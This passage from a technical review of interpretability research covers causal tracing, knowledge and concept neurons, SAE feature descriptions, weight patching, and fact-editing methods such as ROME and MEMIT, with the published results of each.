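3. Adjust that share until each relation has between two and five neurons per fact on average.

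The data covered 27,738 facts, with an average of 8.63 wordings per relation. The method found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, but this number is weak evidence of how widely BERT spreads a fact, because step 3 sets the range in advance. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Some of the neurons must therefore be tied to the relation, such as "capital of", rather than to a particular country.

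Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the right answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for their high activation changed the probability by less than 2% in both tests. The drop from zeroing is partly expected, because the attribution score used to choose the neurons already estimates the effect of zeroing them. Zeroing also left 71% of the original probability on average, so these neurons contribute to the answer but do not hold all of the knowledge.

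A better test used web texts that had not been used to select the neurons. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the subject, with random words blanked out. The neurons therefore respond to more than the subject's name. They could still promote "Dublin" whenever the model is about to predict it, because the answer was the missing word only in the first group of texts.

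Dai and colleagues found most knowledge neurons in the top layers. They scored neurons only at the blank, where BERT produces its answer, so they could not have found any at the subject. Their result therefore does not contradict the early site found by causal tracing. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses a later version of their attribution method, adapted to different architectures, as its baseline for locating neurons, but argues that features are better units of analysis.

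### From example texts to concept neurons

Causal tracing and knowledge neurons need a question with a right answer. A concept such as hate speech has none, so researchers often represent it by a concept direction computed from example texts. In *NEAT*, the researchers ran GPT-2 large on 2,000 texts that express a concept and saved the last layer's activation at every token. They averaged over the tokens of each text, then over the texts:

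**c** = average over texts of (average over tokens of **h**)

They then fed **c** back into the model as if it were the embedding of a single token, silenced each neuron in turn, and added up the absolute changes in the log-probabilities of a list of concept words. The neurons with the largest totals are the concept neurons. Testing each of GPT-2 large's 184,320 neurons on all 2,000 texts would take about 369 million comparisons, while using the average, **c**, takes only one per neuron.

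An average over texts about a concept also contains whatever all texts have in common, such as frequent words and ordinary grammar. Subtracting the average over neutral texts would remove much of this, but the method omits that step. Feeding a last-layer activation into the first layer is also a compromise, because the first layer normally receives embeddings.

To study gender, the researchers built one direction from biographies with male stereotypes and another from biographies with female stereotypes, then looked for neurons that affected one list of gendered words more than the other. They tested the model's judgment of the gender of people in short biographies by comparing the total probabilities it assigned to masculine and feminine words. Silencing 11 "male" neurons reduced accuracy on men from 98.4% to 5.0%, while accuracy on women rose from 95.1% to 99.2%. Silencing a single "female"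 neuron reduced accuracy on women to 13.9%.

These neurons strongly influence the choice between "he" and "she". A score of 5% on men and 99% on women means that the model now favours feminine words for nearly everyone. A model without information about gender would choose at random and score about 50% on both groups, so this model could still distinguish men from women internally.

The hate-speech test is weaker. The researchers silenced ten neurons and measured the probability of the correct last word in ten hateful sentences, taken from the same 2,000 texts. The average probability fell to about 0.000005, which is about a quarter of what it would be if every word in GPT-2's vocabulary were equally likely. Silencing these neurons may have disrupted the model's predictions in general, and the researchers didn't test harmless sentences to check.

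### Tracing several components together

Scoring components one at a time can miss those that can substitute for each other. If two attention heads can each supply "Seattle", the answer disappears only when both are corrupted. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured pairs of heads and pairs of MLP layers in the small GPT-2 model and found that their joint effect often differed from the sum of their separate effects.

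Their method reverses the direction of causal tracing by inserting corrupted activations into a clean run and looking for the set that does most damage. Trying every set would take far too long, so they give each component a dial m between 0 and 1 and replace its output with

(1 − m) × normal output + m × corrupted output

Gradient descent adjusts all the dials together to increase the effect. A penalty that grows during the search pushes each dial to 0 or 1 and limits how many stay on. In a test of gender bias in GPT-2 medium, this method achieved an effect of 0.203 with 10% of the attention heads, in 1.6 minutes. Choosing the heads with the strongest individual effects gave 0.191 in 2.8 minutes. Adding one head at a time and retesting after each addition gave 0.208, but was far slower, taking nearly six hours to reach 40% of the heads.

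The choice of method also changed the apparent location. Among MLP neurons in the same model, the joint search favored the first layer more, while the individual ranking favored later layers. Neither result establishes where the model stores the bias. Corrupting many first-layer neurons disturbs the input to every later layer, so the damage can be large even if those neurons have no special connection to gender. Yan and colleagues also note that gradient descent may not find the best set and that they tested mostly small models.

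### Other architectures

Most of the evidence for the early site comes from GPT-style models, and the relative importance of MLPs and attention varies even among these. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, Meng and colleagues again found a strong MLP effect at the last subject token, but attention in the first layers mattered more than in GPT-2. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports a larger difference in Qwen models, where factual recall depended more on attention than on MLPs. Searching only the MLP layers of those models could therefore miss much of what matters for recall. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) extends the search for important activations to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

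Mixture-of-experts models replace each MLP layer with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Restoring the whole layer's output does not show which expert was responsible, so Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) also restored one expert's contribution at a time in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They measured how much the score of the right answer rose relative to that of a chosen wrong answer. They used 128 facts to select a layer and an expert in each model, and another 128 to test the choice.

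| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts used per token | 8 of 128 | 2 of 8 |
| Selected layer | 44 of 48 | 19 of 32 |
| Score recovered by the whole layer | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Score recovered by the selected expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Selected expert compared with other active experts | +0.400 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, one expert accounted for 51.4% of the layer's effect. Its contribution was specific to the fact, since inserting the same expert's contribution from a different fact changed the score by −0.032. In Mixtral, the selected expert did worse than the other active one, but the pair the router chose recovered 0.303 more than randomly sampled pairs, so the effect came from the two experts together.

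The Qwen3 result falls well short of locating a fact in one expert, because restoring the expert never made the right answer the model's top prediction. The researchers also intervened only at the last token of the prompt, so they could not tell which experts add information at the subject's tokens.

### From a run back to the weights

All these methods find where information is present or where the model uses it during a run, but finding the weights that store it takes a further step. A clean residual-stream activation at layer 15 combines contributions from all the earlier layers, so restoring it can bring back the answer "Seattle" without showing which layers supplied the link to the Space Needle.

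Restoring only MLP outputs narrows the search, but ten MLP layers of GPT-2 XL still contain about 205 million weights. An MLP's output also depends on its input, so restoring it may help because the layer's own weights hold the fact, or because an earlier layer has already added the fact to the residual stream and this layer passes it on in a different form. Knowledge neurons narrow the search further, to particular key and value vectors. But a high attribution score shows only that the answer depends on that neuron's activation, and the information that activates the neuron may come from elsewhere in the model.

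Hase and colleagues make the same distinction. In their view, causal tracing shows where activations carry factual information during a run. This turned out to be a poor guide to which weights to edit. Lu and colleagues also say that their expert effects do not identify where a model stores knowledge. Researchers have tried to connect activation results to weights by changing the weights at the traced location, or by patching weights instead of activations.

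Geva and colleagues also read the weights directly. Whenever attention extracted the right answer, they converted each head's value and output matrices into a table of word pairs, using Dar and colleagues' method, and checked whether the answer was among the top ten entries for any of the subject's tokens. At least one head met this test for 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In those cases, the run shows that attention supplied the answer, and the weights contain a matching link between subject and answer. In the remaining 60% to 70%, the link may depend on information the MLPs added to the subject's representation, which a table built from token embeddings alone leaves out.

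## Do weight-based and activation-based methods find the same places?

Embedding searches and causal tracing should identify the same places if both show where knowledge is stored, but very few studies have directly compared weight-based and activation-based methods. The closest comparisons test locating methods on planted information, compare two descriptions of the same neuron, or swap parts between two related models. None runs a purely static search and causal tracing on the same concept to check whether the results match.

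### Planted sentences and memorised passages

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, trained known weights to store sentences, then tested whether locating methods could find those weights. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, picked 0.1% or 1% of its neurons at random, and trained only those neurons' value vectors until the copy had memorised the sentence. They scored each locating method by recall, the share of the changed neurons that it identified.

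A second benchmark uses text that models memorised in ordinary training. The researchers collected 505 passages that Pythia 2.8B, an open model, could continue almost word for word for 48 tokens. Each method selected 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the first, and the researchers zeroed them. If a method chose well, the model should lose the target passage but still be able to reproduce the other memorised passages.

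They tested five methods:

- Zero each neuron in turn and record how much worse the model predicts the text.
- Multiply the size of each neuron's activation by the length of its value vector, and average over the text.
- Use integrated gradients, the technique behind knowledge neurons.
- Learn a mask. This multiplies every neuron's activation by an adjustable number and trains the numbers so that the model still recites the text with as few neurons as possible. The method called Slimming allows intermediate values.
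- Learn a mask whose values training pushes towards 0 or 1 (Hard Concrete).

The table gives results for Pythia 2.8B as percentages. For the recall columns, each method selected as many neurons as the researchers had changed. The last two columns give the change in the share of tokens the model predicted correctly.

| Method | Recall, 0.1% planted | Recall, 1% planted | Target passage | Other passages |
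|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 48.5 | 34.3 | −53.2 | −10.5 |
| Slimming | 48.3 | 37.0 | −45.1 | −7.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.0 | 11.6 | −30.3 | −2.1 |
| Zeroing in turn | 16.5 | 10.6 | −25.9 | −2.5 |
| Activation times length | 21.6 | 7.8 | −25.5 | −6.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

All the methods did far better than chance, and the two learned masks did best. Chang and colleagues think this is because a mask selects neurons together, while the other methods score them one at a time. They also report that both benchmarks rank the five methods in the same order, but this is only approximately true. For example, in both Pythia models, the simple activation score beat integrated gradients when the sentence was in 0.1% of the vectors.

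The masks were also less specific. Hard Concrete removed about half of the target passage and a tenth of the others, whereas integrated gradients removed less of the target and very little of anything else. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons for one postal address often harmed other addresses, and removing those for a famous line from a poem, Shakespeare or the Bible harmed other famous lines. Either the method picked some of the wrong neurons or the model uses the same neurons for related texts, and the deletion test can't distinguish between these explanations.

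None of the five methods is static, because all of them run the model on the text they are meant to locate. The activation score comes closest, because it uses the length of each value vector, which is a property of the weights, but it also needs an activation. A researcher could easily test a static search on the planted benchmark by averaging the embeddings of the sentence's main words and checking whether the changed value vectors rank high in similarity to that average. A failure would be hard to interpret, though, because the vectors had other contents before the sentence was planted, and a small change could store the sentence without making a vector resemble it.

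A method called "static" may also use more than the weights. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) use the term for their own method, which scores neurons by their importance to a particular prediction. They report that it did better than seven other methods on three measures. They also observe that most static methods, in their sense of the term, find only neurons that contribute directly to the prediction, and they add a separate method for finding the neurons that activate those.

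Planting has its own weaknesses. Chang and colleagues assume that every vector they trained helps to store the sentence, but some may have changed without contributing. Their results support this, since recall rose when they planted the sentence in a tenth as many vectors, even though random guessing would do worse at that task. Boglioni and colleagues also criticise the training for updating only the chosen vectors and not mixing in ordinary text.

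Their own benchmark, LACUNA, does mix in ordinary text, which updates all the weights. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and assigned each group a separate random 5% of the eligible weights. After unlearning three groups, they measured the chance that a random weight from the planted set had a higher change score than one outside it. A method that changes weights indiscriminately scores 0.5. For email addresses in the one-billion-parameter model, the best ordinary method scored 0.515, compared with 0.915 for a method given the locations of the right weights.

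AlphaEdit, one of the ordinary methods, edits layers that earlier causal tracing studies had pointed to. It was no more precise within those layers than overall. This is only weak evidence against causal tracing, because Boglioni and colleagues did not run causal tracing on their models and had planted the details at random across almost all the layers. Facts that a model learns in the usual way may be less scattered.

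### What triggers a feature and what it causes

More evidence comes from descriptions of single neurons, which can summarise either the texts that activate a neuron most or its vocabulary projection. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared the two on MLP neurons and on SAE features. They used two tests:

1. In the trigger test, a language model reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the average peak activation is higher on the first five.
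2. In the effect test, the researchers force the feature's activation to high values while the model continues openings such as "I think". They do the same with two random features. A judge reads the description and picks which of the three sets of texts it fits, so guessing scores 33%.

The table gives pass rates in percent. The combined description also uses a third method, which amplifies the feature on random prompts and records which tokens gain or lose most.

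| Features | Trigger: texts | Trigger: projection | Trigger: combined | Effect: texts | Effect: projection | Effect: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual-stream SAE | 56.6 | 50.1 | 66.6 | 49.2 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP SAE | 50.4 | 20.9 | 55.7 | 35.1 | 37.2 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual-stream SAE | 30.3 | 18.2 | 36.0 | 71.8 | 64.2 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MLP neurons | 85.6 | 71.2 | 86.2 | 36.9 | 45.8 | 41.8 |

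Activating texts predicted triggers better than vocabulary projection did in all four rows. Vocabulary projection predicted effects better in three of them, but for MLP features in Gemma the gap was about two points and both methods were close to chance. In the fourth, Llama's residual stream, activating texts predicted both triggers and effects better, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues present the split between the two methods as holding throughout.

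The high trigger scores for neurons should be interpreted with care because a neuron nearly always has some activation, so even a useless description would pass about half the time. An SAE feature may not activate on any of the ten sentences, in which case its description fails.

Texts that activate a feature can therefore be a poor guide to what the feature does. In one example, a feature fired mainly on sentences about business and competition but promoted words about war. Together, these suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that steering a model with SAE features worked two to three times better once they left out features that had little effect on the output.

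Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared 100 pairs of descriptions by hand. In 41% of the pairs, the two descriptions were similar. In 23%, they covered different but compatible aspects of the feature, and in another 23%, the description from the projection was broader than the one from the texts. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so the full set probably contains more disagreement.

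However, this mostly compares inputs with outputs, and only partly compares activations with weights. Vocabulary projection did badly on triggers at least partly because the researchers projected the vector that a feature writes. The natural place to look for triggers would be the key vector, or its equivalent in an SAE. ROTATE, which analyzes key vectors, produced descriptions that beat activation-based ones in most comparisons.

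*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on transcoders, networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using many sparsely active features. Its method, WeightLens, compares a feature's encoder vector with every token embedding and keeps only tokens that stand out by at least four standard deviations. It also finds earlier features that write in the direction of that vector and adds their tokens to the candidates. It then runs the model on each candidate token and discards those that do not activate the feature. For features that respond to particular tokens whatever the context, the resulting descriptions matched or beat those based on activating texts. For features that depend on context, the paper uses a second method that relies on activations.

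The final check matters because weights contain many connections that are never used. Superposition forces the vectors of unrelated features to overlap. In the earlier example of three colours in a plane, a neuron that reads red has a connection of −1/2 to green that serves no purpose. Golimblevskaia and colleagues treat a connection as meaningful only if it is far stronger than the others, but even then some strong connections disappear in particular contexts.

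### Swapping weights instead of activations

A component's activation depends on its own weights and on the input it receives from earlier layers. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two influences by comparing a base model with a version trained further to follow instructions, using the same prompt for both.

To swap an activation, the researchers overwrite the output of one attention head or neuron in the base model with its output in the trained model. That output includes the effect of all the trained layers before it. To swap weights, they copy the component's weights into the base model. The component's input still comes from the base model's own earlier layers, so any gain must come from the copied weights.

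They measure the gain with a direction that stands for the instruction. This is the average difference between the trained model's residual stream with the instruction in the prompt and without it. If F is the similarity between a model's stream and this direction at a chosen layer, the score of a swap is

(F after the swap − F in the base model) / (F in the trained model − F in the base model)

If F is 0.2 in the base model and 0.7 in the trained model, a swap that raises F from 0.2 to 0.3 recovers 20% of the gap (0.1 out of 0.5).

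The two kinds of swap identified different components. For the instruction to answer in capital letters, activation swaps in Llama 3.2 3B mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, while weight swaps mostly identified neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the top heads from the activation swaps badly damaged the behaviour, but putting only those heads back into the base model recovered little of it. Removing the top neurons from the weight swaps did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more of the behaviour.

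Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons are candidate sources of the behaviour, while the middle heads collect the signal and pass it on. They call a component a source if its changed weights help to recreate the trained model's internal state in the base model. Which components qualify depends on the two models compared and on the size of the components. The definition doesn't identify an ultimate origin, and it excludes weights that both models share, even if the behaviour would fail without them. A weight swap therefore couldn't locate knowledge of the Harry Potter books if both models had it.

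The method may also partly explain the division between neurons and heads. The researchers copied every weight for a neuron, but only the query and output matrices for a head, because heads in some models share their key and value matrices. Weight swaps therefore omit the effect of a head's value matrix, which activation swaps include, so they may underestimate the role of heads.

To connect the two sets of results, the team looked for the neurons that feed into the 20 best heads from the activation swaps. Averaged over six instructions, the overlap between these neurons and those found by weight swaps was 0.35, and it was 0.54 for the best-matching head. This fits the account that neurons feed into heads, but the search for these neurons used the same weight changes as the weight swaps, so some overlap was likely anyway.

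The researchers recovered much of the full ranking by copying only each neuron's gate vector or only its input vector, but much less by copying only its value vector. The vocabulary projections of late neurons were also easier to interpret than those of the early candidate sources. A static search of value vectors for words about capital letters would therefore be more likely to find the neurons that carry out the instruction than the ones that first detect it. However, the study concerns a behaviour that training added, and its results may not hold for facts.

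Testing every neuron separately by swapping weights took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for a 13-billion-parameter one, on three consumer graphics cards. The researchers also used an approximation that multiplies each weight's change by the slope of F with respect to that weight. This took 6 seconds for the smaller model and 28 seconds for the larger, but its top 1,000 neurons matched 80% of the exact method's in the smaller model and only 49% in the larger.

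### A readable value vector that rarely fires

Suppose a neuron's value vector decodes to "wizard", "wand" and "Hogwarts", but the neuron fires only once in 100,000 tokens, with an activation of 3. If its static score for "wizard" is 2.2, firing adds 3 × 2.2 = 6.6 to the model's score for that word, which multiplies the word's probability by about 700 before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

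Vocabulary projection would rank this neuron near the top of a list of Harry Potter neurons. An activation-based survey of 10,000 tokens would have a 90% chance of missing it, while in two million tokens it should fire about 20 times. The results differ here because the 10,000-token sample is too small, and the static result better indicates what the neuron can do.

If the neuron still never fires on two million tokens, its trigger may be missing from the texts, or its threshold may be so high that no real input reaches it. The token list would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

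This problem occurs in practice with SAE features. In some SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, up to 29% of the features are "dead", meaning they never fired on the texts used to describe them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these and tried to activate each with 1,600 prompts based on the tokens it promotes or suppresses. They succeeded with 62% of the residual stream features and 9% of the MLP features. In 73% of the successes, the prompt was a start marker followed by a single token.

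This shows that many dead features can fire and that their token lists help show how to make them fire. It is weaker evidence that they do anything in ordinary text. The residual stream contains the embedding of the current token, and Gemma 2 has tied embeddings, so a feature that promotes a token may respond to that token almost automatically. That would also explain why the method worked much less often in MLP layers. To find out whether the wizard neuron matters, a researcher would have to activate it with natural sentences, then remove it and see whether the model's answers change.

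### A layer that passes on earlier information

In the opposite kind of disagreement, a layer looks important during a run, but another layer's weights contain the fact. Suppose layers 3, 4 and 5 each respond to "Space Needle" by adding one unit of an internal signal that means "in Seattle" but doesn't resemble any word. A neuron in layer 15 reads this signal and writes "Seattle", with an activation of max(0, s − 2), where s is the signal's strength.

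In the clean run, s is 3, so the neuron's activation is 1 and the model answers "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the early layers don't detect the subject, and both numbers are 0. Restoring layer 4 alone raises s to 1, which is still below the threshold, so the neuron stays inactive. Restoring the output of layer 15 fully restores the answer. Single-layer tracing therefore attributes the whole effect to layer 15 and none to layers 3 to 5, even though layer 15 contains nothing about the Space Needle and would have the same effect for any landmark in Seattle.

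If a second model is identical except that its layers 3 to 5 have never learned about the Space Needle, copying layer 15 from the first model changes nothing, because the weights are the same. The weight swap therefore correctly rules out layer 15 as the source. But copying layer 3, 4 or 5 alone also fails, since s reaches only 1. The answer returns only when all three layers are copied together. Sun and colleagues saw similar thresholds among early neurons, where removing a fairly small group caused a sudden collapse that could not be attributed to any single neuron.

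Vocabulary projection would also miss the weights that connect the Space Needle to its city. It decodes the value vector in layer 15 to "Seattle" but gets nothing recognisable from the vectors in layers 3 to 5, where the connection is made. A static search and single-layer tracing would then agree on layer 15 even though both had missed the earlier weights. Restoring several layers at once, as Meng and colleagues did, would reveal the early group but locate it less precisely.

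### Inputs, costs and typical errors

The table compares the main families of methods but leaves out probing and circuit discovery, which Zhang and colleagues count as separate families. Some of the errors listed appeared in experiments, and others follow from how the methods work.

| Method | Inputs needed | Cost | What it measures | Typical false positives | Typical misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
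| Vocabulary projection and embedding search | None | One matrix multiplication per set of vectors | Resemblance between weights and words | Neurons that rarely fire; chance overlaps between vectors | Internal signals that match no word |
| Activating texts | A large text collection | One pass over the collection for all neurons | What makes a neuron fire | Neurons that respond to a concept but barely affect the output | Triggers missing from the collection |
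| Causal tracing | Prompts with known answers | One run per token and layer, repeated for each draw of noise | Where a clean activation restores the answer | Layers that pass on earlier information | Components that work only in combination |
| Neuron ablation and attribution | Prompts with known answers | From a few dozen gradient calculations per prompt to one run per neuron | How far the answer depends on each neuron | Neurons that the model needs for all kinds of text | Neurons that others can replace |
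| Learned masks | The text to locate | A short training run per text | Which small set of neurons can still produce the text | Neurons shared with related texts | Neurons outside the set that training settles on |
| Weight patching | Two related models, prompts and a measure of the behaviour | Seconds if approximate, days if exact | Whether a component's changed weights restore the behaviour | Unrelated training changes that happen to raise the measure | Knowledge that both models share; components that work only in combination |

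## Does locating a fact show which weights to change?

If causal tracing finds the layers that store a fact, changing the weights in those layers should change the fact. Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (rank-one model editing) on this reasoning, and took its success as evidence that tracing had located the fact correctly.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

Their tracing experiments had pointed to the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. They conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well, so changing one layer should be enough to make the model output Paris as the Space Needle's location.

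ROME changes only the layer's output matrix W, whose columns are the value vectors. It treats W as a linear associative memory, which is a matrix that returns a stored output for each stored input. The input is an activation pattern, a list of the activations of all the layer's neurons at one token. (Meng and colleagues call this a key too, but it is different from a single neuron's key vector.) The edit has three steps:

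1. Find the subject's activation pattern **k**ₛ. The researchers run the model on "Space Needle" after 50 short random prefixes and average the activations at the last subject token.
2. Find a new output **v**ₙ. Gradient descent searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.
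3. Change W so that **k**ₛ produces **v**ₙ, with as little effect as possible on other patterns.

If **r** = **v**ₙ − W**k**ₛ is the gap between the desired output and the current one, the new matrix is

W + **r**(C⁻¹**k**ₛ)ᵀ / (**k**ₛᵀC⁻¹**k**ₛ)

The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix. Multiplying the new matrix by **k**ₛ gives W**k**ₛ + **r**, which is **v**ₙ. The matrix C records how strongly the neurons fire, separately and together, on a sample of Wikipedia text. Its inverse directs the change towards firing patterns that are rare in ordinary text.

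For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and **k**ₛ is (1, 1). Then C⁻¹**k**ₛ is (0.25, 1) and the denominator is 1.25. The edit shifts the output by 0.2**r** for a subject with the pattern (1, 0) and by 0.8**r** for one with the pattern (0, 1). Without C, both shifts would be 0.5**r**. The edit changes the first neuron's output weights less because that neuron is more active on ordinary text.

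The formula can fail badly if the denominator is abnormal. *KnowledgeDebugger* reports that a single edit placing China in Antarctica raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity 50-fold. The denominator and the update size were both outside their usual ranges by a factor of about a thousand. Earlier studies had linked such collapses to single-token subjects at the start of the prompt.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements to insert into a model. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and it generalises if the same holds for rewordings. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer should still have the higher probability. The table gives the percentage of cases that passed each test in GPT-2 XL.

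| Method | New answer | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Editing the knowledge neurons did little better than no edit, even though an attribution method had chosen those neurons for the fact in question. The choice of neurons may not be the cause, because the edit changes weights more crudely, by adding scaled word embeddings.

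ROME worked best at the last subject token, and its edits generalised best around layer 18, close to the peak that tracing found for MLP outputs. Meng and colleagues read this match as confirmation that these layers store the facts. But step 2 optimises the new output until the model gives the desired answer, and this optimisation might work just as well in a layer that never stored the old fact.

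### Editing thousands of facts

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to many facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, also relies on causal tracing, but uses it to choose a range of layers. In GPT-J, they chose layers 3 to 8. For each of these layers, the change to the output matrix is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the activation patterns of the new subjects, and the columns of R are the corresponding gaps. C₀ serves the same purpose as C, but includes a constant multiplier that sets how strongly to protect existing associations. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new output to be exactly right, while MEMIT minimises the squared error, which allows a compromise among thousands of facts.

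MEMIT first finds the residual stream at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. It then edits layers 3 to 8 in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% after ROME had made the same edits one by one. Accuracy on unrelated facts was 27.0% before editing, 26.6% after MEMIT and 0.9% after ROME.

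### Edit success and tracing for the same fact

These results are averages over many facts. They don't show whether tracing one particular fact helps to edit it. Hase and colleagues tested this on the 652 facts they had traced in GPT-J. They used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at nine layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

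where P is the probability of the false answer. If P rises from 0.02 to 0.90, the edit achieves 90% of the possible gain. The researchers compared this score with the share of the right answer's lost probability that tracing restored at the same layer.

Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success, measured by the rewrite score, was −0.13 at that layer and close to zero at most others. If tracing showed where to edit, the correlation should have been positive. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

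The 94.7% is weaker evidence than it seems, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last. Much of the variance must come from the failures at layer 28, and tracing had little left to predict because nearly every other edit succeeded. However, the conclusion also holds where results varied more. For fine-tuning a single layer, the choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variance and tracing added 0.2 percentage points. For ROME's success on rewordings, the choice of layer explained 27.9% and tracing added 2.4 points. The results were similar in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

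The best layer to edit also depends on what the edit must preserve. Hase and colleagues measured how well the edited model still predicted descriptions of the subject that it had written before the edit. Editing later layers generally gave better results on this measure, which is mostly the opposite of the pattern in the other scores.

### Making the edit more like the trace

Causal tracing restores a true answer rather than inserting a false one, so Hase and colleagues tried four other editing problems. They used ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of one layer and fine-tuning of five layers. Their example prompt is about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. The table gives the range of results across the four methods.

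| Editing problem | Goal of the edit | Variance explained by layer (%) | Added by tracing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original) | Answer "Sweden" | 67.7–94.7 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Give the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 6.7–75.1 | 0–1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 64.3–92.5 | 0–0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 38.3–90.5 | 0–1.1 |
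| Fact Forcing | Answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject | 34.5–69.7 | 0.3–3.2 |

The Fact Erasure result is the most surprising, because knowing where a fact is should help in removing it. Tracing helped most with Fact Forcing, which uses the same noisy input as tracing and also tries to restore the right answer. Even there, the gain was at most 3.2 points, and always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. Fact Forcing also has little practical use, because there is little reason to make a model answer questions about subjects hidden by noise.

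### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Tracing may miss the place where the model stores the fact, for example by identifying a layer that only passes it on. If so, a better locating method might still predict which edits succeed. Hase and colleagues also tried zeroing activations instead of restoring them, which predicted success no better. But both methods intervene on activations, so they could miss the right place for the same reason.

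An edit could also override the old fact without erasing it. Suppose layer 15 adds 8 to the score of "Seattle", and an edit at layer 6 causes the model to add 12 to the score of "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", although the weights in layer 15 are unchanged. *KnowledgeDebugger* has an example that fits this explanation. When GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in", words related to South Africa first appear among the top ten logit-lens tokens at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 to make the answer "Germany", "Germany" is already at the top by layer 24. The model evidently processes the new answer differently from the old one, though this is only one edit.

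Hase and colleagues suggest another possibility: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This resembles Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers, but the two teams disagree about how plausible it is. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that changing the order of layers has little effect on a transformer, while Hase and colleagues cite evidence that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage. Such damage would make it surprising if a fact could enter the residual stream at almost any layer.

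Tracing could therefore locate a fact correctly and still be useless for choosing where to edit. Hase and colleagues think it helped in another way, by drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

### Truthfulness edits at random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made the same point about a behaviour, truthfulness. They started with an existing method for Alpaca-7B, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. The method trains a classifier on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers, and adds a "truthful" direction to those heads' outputs.

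In an initial test, adding such directions at the selected heads made answers much more truthful and informative than adding them at 16 random heads, which often had no noticeable effect. But the researchers had computed the directions from the same activations they used to select the heads. A head with a poor classifier would get a noisy direction, so the intervention itself was weaker at random heads.

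Wang and Veitch then looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads by training the edit on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. The best edit at the selected heads worked about as well as one that could use every head, but the best edits at random heads were often just as good. When the researchers tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were each enough on their own, and none of those five had an accurate classifier.

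In these experiments, success at the selected heads was no evidence that truthfulness is located there. However, the test didn't fully isolate the chosen heads. The edit could write only through them, but its strength depended on the outputs of all the heads in the same layer, so a "single-head" edit could use information that the chosen head didn't carry. The selected heads also did slightly better when the researchers scored the model on the probabilities of fixed answers rather than on the text it wrote. Truthfulness may also be easier to induce from many places than a single fact about the Space Needle is, because it affects answers to all kinds of questions.

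### Removing the old answer

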